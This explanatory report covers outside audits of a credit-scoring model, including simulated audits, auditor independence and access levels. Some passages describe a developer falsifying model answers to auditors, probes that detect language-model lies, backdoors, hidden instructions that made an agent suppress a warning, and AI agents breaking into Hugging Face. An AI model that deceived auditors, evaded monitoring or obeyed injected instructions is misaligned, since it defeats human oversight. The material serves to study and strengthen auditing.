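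Poor use of records also seems to have distorted the compensation. The government paid 44,000 people at least €30,000 each. Many qualified because the tax authority had supposedly stopped their allowance without sending a letter first. *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (NL Times, June 2026) summarised an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources said at least 20,000 of these people were not victims. A register of the letters existed, but the government assumed it was incomplete and believed the parents instead. Government auditors have since found no reason to doubt the register's accuracy. The ministry says it can't say how many people were wrongly compensated without reassessing every file.

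Believing the parents was understandable after years in which officials had not believed them. Still, the government could have tested the register by comparing a sample of its entries with letters that parents had kept.

### The missing outcomes of refused applicants

Even a perfect outcome record has a gap, because the bank never learns whether the people it refuses would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* illustrates it with bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them.

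This can hide unequal treatment. Suppose the bank receives applications from 8,000 people in group A and 2,000 in group B in one quarter. It approves 4,800 from group A and 960 from group B, and 95% of the approved borrowers in each group repay, so the model seems equally accurate for both. But suppose 40% of the refused applicants in group A and 70% of those in group B would have repaid. The bank has turned away 22% of the reliable applicants in group A and 44% of those in group B, and it cannot see this difference in its records.

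Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that equal results among approved applicants do not guarantee equal results among all applicants. One common test measures what share of the people who would repay get a loan. If the bank calculates this only for people who got a loan, the share is 100% for every group, so the test can never find a difference.

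Lenders often fill the gap with estimates, a practice called reject inference. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes versions that extrapolate from approved applicants or give more weight to those who resemble the refused ones. This costs little, but errors in the estimates carry over into the comparison. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the error in a group's estimated repayment rate equals its refusal rate times the average error for its refused applicants. The bank refuses 52% of group B. If its estimate for these people is 10 points too low, it will underestimate the whole group's repayment rate by 5.2 points.

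### Finding out about refused applicants

The most direct remedy is to approve some borderline applicants at random. Karlan and Zinman did this with a South African lender in 2004 (*Expanding Credit Access*, 2007). Loan officers refused 787 first-time applicants they considered borderline, and a program then randomly selected 325 of them for the officers to approve. The officers approved only 53% of those selected, because they had a financial reason to avoid risky loans. Nobody told the applicants that chance had played a part.

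The loans carried an interest rate of 200% a year and made a profit, though a much smaller one than the lender's ordinary loans. Karlan and Zinman also had an independent firm survey the applicants' households six to twelve months later, including those who were rejected again. The people given a second chance were more likely to have kept their jobs, had higher incomes and went hungry less often, but they were under more stress. Repayment records alone would not have shown the benefits or the stress.

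The bank could approve 100 randomly chosen applicants a year with scores of 600 to 619, just below the cut-off. If 15 defaulted and each default cost €6,000, it would lose €90,000. It would know only that the default rate in that score range was probably between 8% and 22%, and it would learn nothing about applicants who score 450. Defaulting also hurts the borrower, and the bank would have to check that consumer credit law allows such loans.

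A cheaper method compares lenient and strict loan officers. Suppose the bank assigns cases to two officers at random, so that both see similar applicants. Out of every 100, the lenient officer approves 60, of whom 54 repay, and the strict officer approves 50, of whom 47 repay. The ten extra approvals produced seven extra repayments, so about 70% of the people whom only the lenient officer would approve can repay. This estimate assumes that the lenient officer would also approve everyone the strict one does. The method also requires the bank to log which officer decided each case, which creates risks for staff.

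*Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to a British high-cost lender that assigned new applicants to examiners in rotation. If examiners held everyone to the same standard, applicants who were only just approved should be equally profitable whatever their group. But borderline immigrant applicants earned the lender £570 more than borderline British-born ones, or nearly four times as much, and borderline older applicants earned it £347 more than younger ones. The examiners had therefore been stricter with immigrants and older people. The researchers found no such difference between men and women.

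The result depended entirely on which outcome was used. The lender judged its examiners by short-run defaults, and that measure showed no sign of bias. Immigrant and older borrowers were more likely to default early than other borrowers who were equally profitable in the long run. An auditor who had only the short-run default figures would have cleared the lender. The software company's definition of default could cause the same problem, because it counts a borrower who pays four months late and then repays everything the same as one who never pays again.

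Statistical methods based on several decision-makers don't always help. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) reports a test with 10,459 home loan applications and ten simulated officers, in which one of the two new methods did about as well as training only on approved applicants.

The bank can also follow up the people it refused. If it has a legal basis, it could ask the credit bureau which of them borrowed elsewhere and repaid. Those loans may have been smaller or had a higher interest rate, so the results are only a rough guide to how these people would have repaid the bank. The bank can learn more from surveys, but many people don't answer a bank that has turned them down. The firm in South Africa reached 80% of its households, partly by sending interviewers to people's homes and workplaces.

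### Comparing approval rates

One comparison avoids the selective labels problem because it doesn't need repayment data. The bank can simply compare how often it approves each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants in the quarter | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Approved | 4,800 | 960 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 48% |

The approval rates differ by 12 percentage points, and their ratio is 48/60, or 0.80. If the bank had approved group B at the same rate as group A, 240 more people would have received a loan.

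One quarter's figures vary by chance even if the bank treats people the same way all year. The 95% interval, which allows for this, is

0.12 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 8,000 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 2,000) = 0.12 ± 0.024

or from about 9.6 to 14.4 points. Chance is therefore a very unlikely explanation for the whole gap. Most of the uncertainty comes from group B, which is smaller.

If an auditor had only 200 applicants from each group and found the same rates, the interval would run from about 2.3 to 21.7 points. She could still say there was probably a gap, but not whether it was small or large. She should also decide in advance which groups to compare. If she made 20 separate comparisons and no real differences existed, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would look significant.

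The gap does not show why the bank approves fewer people in group B. Suppose the applicants differ in how long they have been in their jobs:

| Time in current job | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|
| A year or more | 4,200 of 6,000 (70%) | 630 of 900 (70%) |
| Less than a year | 600 of 2,000 (30%) | 330 of 1,100 (30%) |
| All applicants | 4,800 of 8,000 (60%) | 960 of 2,000 (48%) |

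Within each row, the bank treats the two groups alike. The whole gap arises because a larger share of people in group B are new in their jobs.

Under EU law, the bank could still be responsible for indirect discrimination. A neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage can count as indirect discrimination unless the organisation can justify it as an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The development record for version 3 shows that the software company rejected an almost equally accurate model that did not use "time in current job", so the bank would have to explain why it needs that input.

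Equal approval rates don't prove fair treatment either. If applicants in group B were on average much more creditworthy, equal rates would mean the bank was holding them to a higher standard. The comparison is most useful for deciding where to look more closely, by replaying decisions and using the methods for learning about refused applicants.

### Using sensitive data to test for bias

The bank can't compare the two groups unless it knows who belongs to which. It usually has applicants' ages, but it may not have their ethnic origin. A model that leaves out ethnic origin can still discriminate, because a postcode or a short time in a job can partly stand in for it, and without a record of ethnic origin no one can measure the result.

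EU data protection law gives special protection to data on ethnic origin, religion, health and some other traits. Article 4a of the AI Act, which the Omnibus added in July 2026, allows organisations to use such data to detect and correct bias. The old rule covered only providers of high-risk systems. The new one also covers deployers such as the bank, as well as providers and deployers of other AI systems, if the bias could affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The text reproduced by Osborne Clarke sets six conditions:

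- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people bound by confidentiality have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
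- Its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not have been enough.

Article 4a does not oblige the bank to test for bias. It also makes an outside audit harder, because the fourth condition, read literally, prevents the bank from sending applicants' ethnic origin to the software company or showing it to an auditor. The auditor could instead write the test program, watch the bank's staff run it and receive only the totals. The six numbers in the first comparison table would be enough to recalculate the gap and its interval.

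The privacy objection is that data collected to detect discrimination can also be used to discriminate. According to Enforcement Tracker, the Dutch tax authority, for example, should have deleted its data on dual nationality by January 2014 but still held them in May 2018, and had used them for automatic risk classification. The data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million. Mondaq reports that in a January 2026 joint opinion on the proposal that became Article 4a, the EU's data protection bodies wanted to limit testing for discrimination to cases where the possible harm from bias is serious enough.

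Supporters of testing can reply that the tax authority used nationality to select people, not to check whether its selection was fair. A separate team that compared investigation rates by nationality might have found the problem years earlier. This reply seems convincing for credit scoring, because a refusal can seriously affect someone's life and the bank can keep the sensitive data away from the people and programs that decide on loans. It is weaker for a shop that wants to collect customers' ethnic origin to test its film recommendations.

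The bank could ask applicants for their ethnic origin on a separate, voluntary form that the loan officer never sees. But if people who fear discrimination leave the form blank, the comparison will miss some of those who matter most. The bank should therefore also report the approval rate of people who didn't answer.

### Effects that leave no row in the database

Some people never apply because they expect a refusal or give up on the online form. Their absence can make the figures look better. Suppose 500 people in group B stop applying, of whom the bank would have approved 60. The bank now approves 900 out of 1,500, or 60%, and the gap with group A disappears even though 60 fewer people get a loan. The bank can look for this by tracking how many people apply from each group, recording the page at which people abandon the form, and comparing its applicants with the population of the area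 it serves.

Loan officers who mostly confirm the system's recommendations may lose the skill to recognise a bad one. ALTAI asks whether a system could de-skill workers and whether the organisation informed and consulted them before introducing it. The bank could give officers a few old cases each year without the score and see whether their judgements get worse over time.

Other harm builds up across several systems. If five banks made independent decisions and each wrongly refused 10% of reliable applicants, all five would refuse only one such applicant in 100,000. If they used the same model and cut-off, all five could refuse one in ten. A landlord or a phone company might then use the same credit data and turn the person away too. Each organisation's log would contain only one ordinary refusal for that person. A supervisor could find the pattern by comparing lenders, and a debt adviser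 might notice it when one person brings in all the refusal letters.

### What impact assessments and affected people can add

Under the AI Act, the bank will have to complete an impact assessment before anyone uses a system, describing the harm the system could cause. The expert group recommends that organisations do a similar assessment before they fill in ALTAI. The sample questions for that assessment cover whether the system might discriminate and whether the organisation has ways to monitor and correct this.

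The assessment is most useful to an auditor if the bank makes each forecast measurable, so that it can be compared with what happened. Since the software company waived the separate test for people who had recently moved from abroad, the bank could name this group in its assessment, count their refusals and successful appeals every month, and decide in advance what figure would make it stop using the model for them.

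Affected people can point out harm that the bank would not have thought to measure. Someone with irregular work might explain that the form accepts only a fixed monthly income, or that a refusal took so long that she lost a flat. The expert group suggests consulting affected people about which definition of fairness to use and asking them for regular feedback once the system is in use.

Whom the bank consults will influence what it hears. Debt advisers mostly meet borrowers whose loans went wrong, while a customer panel includes only people the bank accepted. The bank should also invite a random selection of refused applicants, pay them for their time, and record what they said and what the bank changed as a result.

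## Choosing an outside auditor and deciding what they may see

The auditor in the invented example can read the bank's records only if the bank and the software company let her, and the AI Act doesn't require them to. Before she starts, someone has to settle what question she will answer, who chooses and pays her, what she may see and for how long, and who decides what she can publish. A bad choice on any of these can make even a skilled auditor's work worthless.

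### The question and the criteria

"Is the credit model fair?" is too vague to audit, because people disagree about what fairness requires. A better question is whether version 3 approved applicants in group B less often than applicants in group A who had been in their jobs equally long. The parties can give this question the four parts that Zhao recommends for an auditable claim. They should also agree in advance how large a gap would count as a failure, because otherwise the bank will be tempted to say that whatever gap the auditor finds is acceptable.

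Many AI audits have no agreed criteria for judging the system. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies seldom make claims about this risk that anyone could cleanly verify. Audits of this risk therefore rest on judgement that outsiders can't inspect, so she wants the evidence to be public. A credit model is easier to judge, because lenders have long measured defaults and approval rates. But EU law doesn't set how large a gap in approval rates counts as discrimination, so the parties to the audit still have to choose a threshold.

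The audited company should not choose the audit's methods. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standards for auditing the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Under these standards, auditors would define their own measures, register them before seeing any results, and widen the scope if they found something unexpected. If an audit's question is narrow, a company can technically keep a promise while the real risk goes unexamined.

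Outside investigators had much tighter limits after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the model library Hugging Face in 2026. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

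An auditor whose fee doesn't depend on her findings may still hope for next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues note that this has caused repeated problems in industries where companies choose their own auditors. They recommend that lead auditors own no shares in the company, that audit firms keep audits separate from consulting, and that people who move between the two sides wait before working on an audit. An audit firm should also avoid depending on one client. In other fields, the warning level is typically reached when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. ALTAI would allow the consultancy that helped design the credit model to audit it, but these rules would not.

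Ghanem and Al-Bander grade the auditor's independence from 0 to 3. People who review their own work get 0, and a second team in the same organisation gets 1. A separate firm that the audited company pays gets 2, the grade Ghanem and Al-Bander give to most outside audits of algorithms. Grade 3 requires a third party, such as a regulator or an insurer, to appoint and pay the auditor and give her enforceable rights of access.

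If the bank pays for an audit of the software company's model, it has some reason to want an accurate result, because it loses money when the model is wrong. It has less reason to want one when the audit covers its own loan officers or could find that it discriminated against customers. A supervisor, an insurer or an industry-wide levy could pay instead. Brundage and colleagues list these options but don't recommend one, because there is little evidence about which works best. Meanwhile, the bank can have its board's audit committee, rather than the lending department, choose the auditor.

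An auditor can also depend on a company without being paid by it. Evaluators of leading AI models need a developer's goodwill to see its next model, so they may soften their criticism. Others face objections to their beliefs. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many see advanced AI as a grave danger. The bank might similarly object to an auditor who had campaigned against automated credit scoring. Her views don't make her measurements wrong, and excluding everybody with strong views would shrink an already small field. She should disclose her ties and document her tests well enough for someone with other views to repeat them.

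### An AI auditor with the same blind spots

Auditors increasingly use AI to go through more records than a person could read. Even an auditor with no ties to the company can miss errors if her tool has the same weaknesses as the system it is checking. Suppose the software company uses a language model to read applicants' incomes from their payslips, and the auditor checks the results with another copy of the same model. If the model mistakes a yearly bonus for monthly pay, both copies will probably do so, and the auditor will report that the results agree.

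Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade separately how far an AI auditor shares its model, tools or hosting with the audited system. If each of the two systems misses a share p of the errors, the share that both miss is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Suppose each misses 10%. If their misses are unrelated, ρ is 0 and both miss only 1% of errors. If they always miss the same errors, ρ is 1 and the figure is 10%, so the second system adds nothing.

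Adding AI reviewers helps less than their number suggests, because n reviewers are equivalent to only n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a test in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent ones. That implies a correlation of about 0.44. At that level, two reviewers would both miss about 5% of errors.

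They also estimated how many of an AI agent's mistakes an outside firm would find and report. In one case, hidden instructions in a supplier's note made the agent suppress a warning. A firm using the agent's own model family would catch an estimated 8.9% of such failures, while a firm using both another company's model and a rule-based program would catch 77.3%. They assumed the inputs instead of measuring them, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

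The auditor can check the payslips with another company's model, write an ordinary program to check anything that follows fixed rules, and read a sample herself. Ghanem and Al-Bander cap the grade at 1 if a supplier won't reveal which model it uses, and they require a named person to sign the opinion.

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades for control, shared technology and evidence. Even a regulator-appointed auditor's audit would get 0 if she ran the company's own model on the company's account of events.

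### Levels of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish several kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. The bank examples are invented.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of her choice | She submits 1,000 made-up applications and reads the results |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as probabilities or the values in one layer of a neural network | She sees the estimated probability of default behind each score |
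| White-box | The whole model, which she can analyse and retrain | She reads the weight the model gives to "time in current job" |
| De facto white-box | The right to run any analysis on the model without copying its parameters | She sends her analysis program to the software company's server |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents, internal test results and details of how people use the system | She learns that the company filled blank answers with 31 months |

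Brundage and colleagues add staff interviews, incident reports, meeting notes and records of decisions.

Outside-the-box access differs in kind from the other levels because it covers documents rather than the model itself. An auditor with every document but no model could not test anything. Full access to the model would show how much weight it gave to time in a job, but the auditor would need the documents to learn that the company had probably recorded some unemployed people as having worked for two and a half years.

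### The argument over black-box access

Casper and colleagues argue that outside auditors cannot audit a model rigorously if they can only send it questions and read the answers. When the paper was written, outside auditors of the leading models mostly had little more access than that. A system accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. She can prove that a failure exists by finding it, but if she finds none, she may have tried the wrong inputs. She is especially likely to miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that somebody planted during training.

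A company that knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor who sees only outputs may be unable to tell which component caused a problem. If the bank refuses an unusual number of people from one town, the cause could be the model or a lending rule that the bank applies afterwards.

With white-box access, the auditor can calculate which small change to an input would affect the result most, instead of trying changes at random. Attacks found this way can also work on closed models. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first developed on open models.

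White-box access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Their example is a chatbot that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. If nobody can tell from the model's internal values whether the user claimed to be liberal or conservative, that is better evidence of equal treatment than sample conversations.

Most of these arguments concern large neural networks, but many credit models are much simpler. If the bank's model is a logistic regression with 20 inputs, white-box access means seeing 20 weights and a constant. An auditor who received exact scores could work these out by changing one input at a time. White-box access to such a model therefore adds little to a good set of queries, and withholding the weights gives the bank little protection.

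*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access. This access gives them concrete evidence about the system itself, works for every type of model, and carries less risk than deeper access. Auditors can also easily repeat their queries, and Cen and Alur consider the results guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That guarantee fails if the company doesn't return the model's real answers, a problem Cen later studied with Goyal and Ho.

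### Three simulated audits

Goyal and colleagues measured how much an auditor gains from deeper access to a model, compared with more data or computing power. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's work in three simulated audits. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could see, how many of the model's answers it received, and how many parameters the probe had. They knew the correct result in every case, so they could measure how often the probe was wrong. They ran each combination 64 times to allow for chance.

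#### Fairness gaps

The probe's first task was to estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, which resembles the bank's 12-point gap in approval rates. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data with five inputs, one of them group membership. During training they penalised some classifiers for treating the groups differently and rewarded others for it, which produced a wide range of gaps. They trained the probe on 1,155 of the classifiers, then used it to estimate the gaps of 253 others, using between 4 and 100 answers at a time.

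More data and a larger probe helped most. Enlarging the probe reduced the average error by 2 to 10 percentage points. With a probe of at least 10,000 parameters, using more answers reduced it by 4 to 10 points. Revealing the classifier's raw scores and all its hidden layers, the steps between input and output, reduced it by only 1 to 3 points.

The gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and both averages become more precise with more outputs, so the auditor should ask for the complete decision log before she argues about the model's parameters.

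#### Falsified answers

Goyal and colleagues then simulated a dishonest developer. When asked about one case, the developer returned the model's answer to a similar case, which the model decided the opposite way with about the same confidence. At the bank, the auditor might submit an application that the model would refuse, and the software company would send back the result for a similar one that the model would approve. The researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers to test whether the probe could identify the false answers.

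They measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen falsified answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.50 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The 78% test result in the record for version 3 is also an AUROC, equal to 0.78.

A probe given only the predictions had an AUROC of about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of answers it received. On average, access to the raw score behind each prediction added 0.08. The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05, perhaps because it keeps information about the case that later layers lose. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model. With all this access, the average AUROC was still only about 0.69, although that average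 includes tests with very little data.

The simulated developer handed over the model's real internal values for the substituted case. A more determined developer might invent those values too, though keeping several layers consistent would be difficult. The bank's auditor has a simpler defence because the bank's model is so small. She can load version 3 from the file with the recorded hash and run it herself, which prevents anyone else from substituting the answers.

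#### Lies by language models

For the third audit, Goyal and colleagues used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In an existing collection of conversations, these models had judged whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instructions, and classified the reply as a lie or not.

Access mattered most here, but nearly all the benefit came from the hidden layer nearest the output, the first one the probe was given. That layer raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, while each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. With this layer, the probe reached 0.92 using only 100 conversations, compared with 0.90 using 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers. With both the layer and 3,000 conversations, it reached 0.98. At 3,000 conversations, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

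The benefit also depended on the model. The probe reached 0.91 on Google's Gemma using only the text of the replies, but 0.78 on Mistral's model. Mistral's model was also the exception in that deeper layers continued to help and extra data could make up for missing access.

The probes performed much worse on new kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues tried them on models that denied knowing something after a user announced harmful intentions, gave a different answer under pressure, or misrepresented themselves in a game. With full access and the most data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance on answers changed under pressure. More access or data sometimes made the results worse, plausibly because the probes had learned to recognise the particular kind of lie in their training data.

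An auditor should not rely on a lie detector that has passed only one kind of test. This caution matters less for the bank's scoring model than it would for a chatbot that explained refusals to customers.

#### What the simulations can show about a bank

Goyal and colleagues conclude that an auditor can sometimes substitute one resource for another. A company that won't open its model could offer more queries or computing power. That would be reasonable if the auditor wanted to measure an approval gap, but not if she suspected false answers, because no amount of data made up for seeing only the predictions. The researchers recommend that audit rules specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose.

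Small synthetic classifiers can show why a particular kind of access helps, since researchers know the truth and can change one thing at a time. They can't show how many applications the bank's auditor needs, because real applications have more than five inputs and some missing values, and loan officers can overrule the result. The probe also learned from more than a thousand similar models with known gaps, while the bank has only three new versions a year. The auditor could estimate an approval gap without a neural network by subtracting one approval rate from the other.

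Some of the comparisons show the best of the 64 runs, but a real auditor could not tell which run was best without already knowing the truth. Better methods, though, might achieve more than these probes with the same resources. Goyal and colleagues also didn't test how much training data, documents, logs or interviews would help. For the bank, those may matter more than hidden layers, because the problem with unemployed borrowers arose before training began.

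### How long and how deep

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI developers. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on what the company tells her. The researchers call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Estimated cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, deliberate concealment |
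| 2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, some training data, decision records, interviews across departments | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, internal messages about safety | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs of all infrastructure, hardware checks, short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

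In January 2026 they considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. The two highest levels were not yet feasible. They recommended level 1 for all leading developers and, soon, level 2 for the most advanced.

The bank's model is much smaller, so an audit of it should cost far less. The bank can still borrow the practice of stating how far the auditor relied on the company's claims. A reader should be able to tell whether the auditor repeated the company's test and got 78% or only passed on the 78% that the company reported.

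Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change. A finding about version 3 is weak evidence about the model that replaced it on 1 July, so the bank should pay for a short follow-up audit after each of the three model changes it makes a year.

Some developers have begun to let evaluators work inside the company. In September 2026, after a similar pledge by Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised independent evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of the promise. Embedded evaluators may see much more than visiting evaluators do, but after a year beside the developers they may start to share the developers' assumptions. Goyal and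 colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and many outside auditors with more independence but less access.

### Who controls publication

Outsiders learn little from an audit if the audited company can remove findings it dislikes. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, because they feared the findings could reveal trade secrets. In the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, which could include almost everything an investigator learns from inside a company.

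Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The company can publish a summary if the auditor confirms that it is fair. Before publication, the company may correct factual errors and respond to the draft, but an arbitrator should settle disputes about what to leave out. For the bank, I would have the auditor write the public summary, because a summary can be fair in every sentence and still leave the main finding to the last page, where readers may miss it.

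### Reasons for refusing access

The software company may fear that an auditor will leak its model to a competitor. The simplest protection is to have the auditor work at the company's office, on the company's computer, under a confidentiality agreement. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear sites in person. Companies considering a merger use a similar arrangement called a "clean room", where a few people can study secrets but take no part in decisions that might benefit from them. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly hire a company's employees.

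If the auditor works on the company's computer, the company could watch which tests she runs and prepare for them next time. The agreement should forbid this and, if possible, the auditor should control the computer while she uses it.

The auditor can also work remotely by sending her analyses to the company's server. Keeping the parameters on the server isn't enough to protect them, because somebody could reconstruct them from certain internal values. Sharing a small sample of the parameters, however, would probably do no harm. Casper and colleagues therefore want a way to settle disputes about particular requests. The auditor could also develop her tests on a mock model with mock data, and the company would then run them on the real model and data.

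Secure enclaves can protect both sides. An enclave is an isolated part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner should be unable to read. The company could put its model in the enclave, the bank could add its records and the auditor her tests, and only the agreed results would come out. Brundage and colleagues report that the non-profit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, though only on small systems that were not in regular use. The size limitation matters less for a credit model, which is small.

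A company can also use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique that Abbaszadeh and colleagues applied to training. The company first commits to one model, much as if it published the model's hash. It can then prove that this model produced a score from the auditor's exact input, without revealing the parameters. The dishonest developer in the simulation could not have produced such a proof for a substituted answer. But the auditor would still need the decision log to check that the bank used the same model for its customers. These proofs take a lot of computing for large models, so they are more practical for smaller ones, such as those used in credit scoring.

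EU data protection law does not forbid every audit of a log that contains personal data, but the bank needs a legal basis for showing the log to an auditor. The log already omits applicants' names, and the bank can give her only the fields she needs and keep the records on its own computers. When bank staff give her totals for ethnic origin, they should merge very small groups first, because a total for two people may reveal something about each of them.

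Cost is a fair objection to unlimited access. The auditor can start with the log and a set of queries, then ask for internals if the results leave her with a question she can't settle from outputs alone. The simulated fairness audits support this order. But if she has reason to suspect false answers, she should insist on running the model herself from the start.

### Trade secrets in court

A company cannot always use trade secrets to avoid explaining an automated decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight, and said trade secrets protected it from having to explain more. According to the Austrian court, the information she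 received suggested that her credit was good.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied. Sending her a complex formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. It might be enough to tell her how different personal data would have changed the result. The bank could tell its applicant, for example, that two years in her job would have lifted her score above the cut-off. An auditor, however, can do more with the formula than with a simple explanation.

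If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The judges also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because the authority or court has to weigh each case individually.

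This right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. It may still cover the bank's decisions even though a loan officer reviews each recommendation. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the same court held that calculating a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

The ruling gives rights to the applicant but not to an auditor the bank hires. The financial supervisor has its own powers under the AI Act, but a private auditor's access depends on her contract. The bank can copy the court's solution by having a neutral expert examine any material the software company claims is secret and decide what the auditor may see.

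### An access agreement for the bank

The following agreement is invented. The software company has to sign it too, so the bank should negotiate the terms before it buys the system, while it can still choose another supplier.

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Question | Did version 3 approve group B less often than group A between 2 March and 1 July, and how much of any gap came from "time in current job"? |
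| Criterion | The bank must justify any gap above 5 percentage points. The parties fix this figure before the auditor sees any results |
| Appointment and fee | The board's audit committee chooses the auditor. The fee is fixed, is below 10% of her firm's yearly income and does not depend on the findings. Her firm does no other work for either company for two years before and after |
| AI tools | She names every AI model she uses and avoids model families used in the bank's lending. She checks a sample herself and signs the opinion |
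| Model | She runs file 7c1e…a904 on an isolated computer at the bank. She may analyse it in any way but not take a copy |
| Records and staff | She sees all log entries for about 13,300 applications, the development record, loan records release 5, complaints and overrides. She chooses whom to interview, without managers present |
| Personal data | The log has no names. Bank staff run her program on data about group membership and give her totals only |
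| Time | Six weeks, then five days after each model change for a year |
| Refusals | A company that refuses a request gives its reason in writing within five days. A neutral expert decides disputes, and the report lists everything she could not see |
| Publication | The board and the supervisor receive the full report. She publishes a summary within 30 days. Both companies may correct facts and ask the neutral expert to remove trade secrets, but they cannot change her conclusion or delay publication |

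## How outside audits have worked in practice

Few real auditors have had terms as good as those in the bank's hypothetical access agreement. New York City and the EU both require outside audits of certain systems, but the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. Journalists who examined welfare systems in the Netherlands and Sweden had no legal mandate and depended on what officials would release. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited outside investigators but set many of the limits on their investigation itself.

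### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial decision software. It covers employers in the city that use automated tools to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. Each year the employer must hire an independent auditor, publish a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool.

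The auditor calculates the tool's selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides it by the rate for the most selected group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.40/0.50, or 0.80. The bank's approval rates of 60% and 48% would give the same ratio. US authorities generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination, under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.30 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might break others.

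For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit. Most of the employers in the sample had hired Cornell University graduates, so the figures may differ for shops or warehouses.

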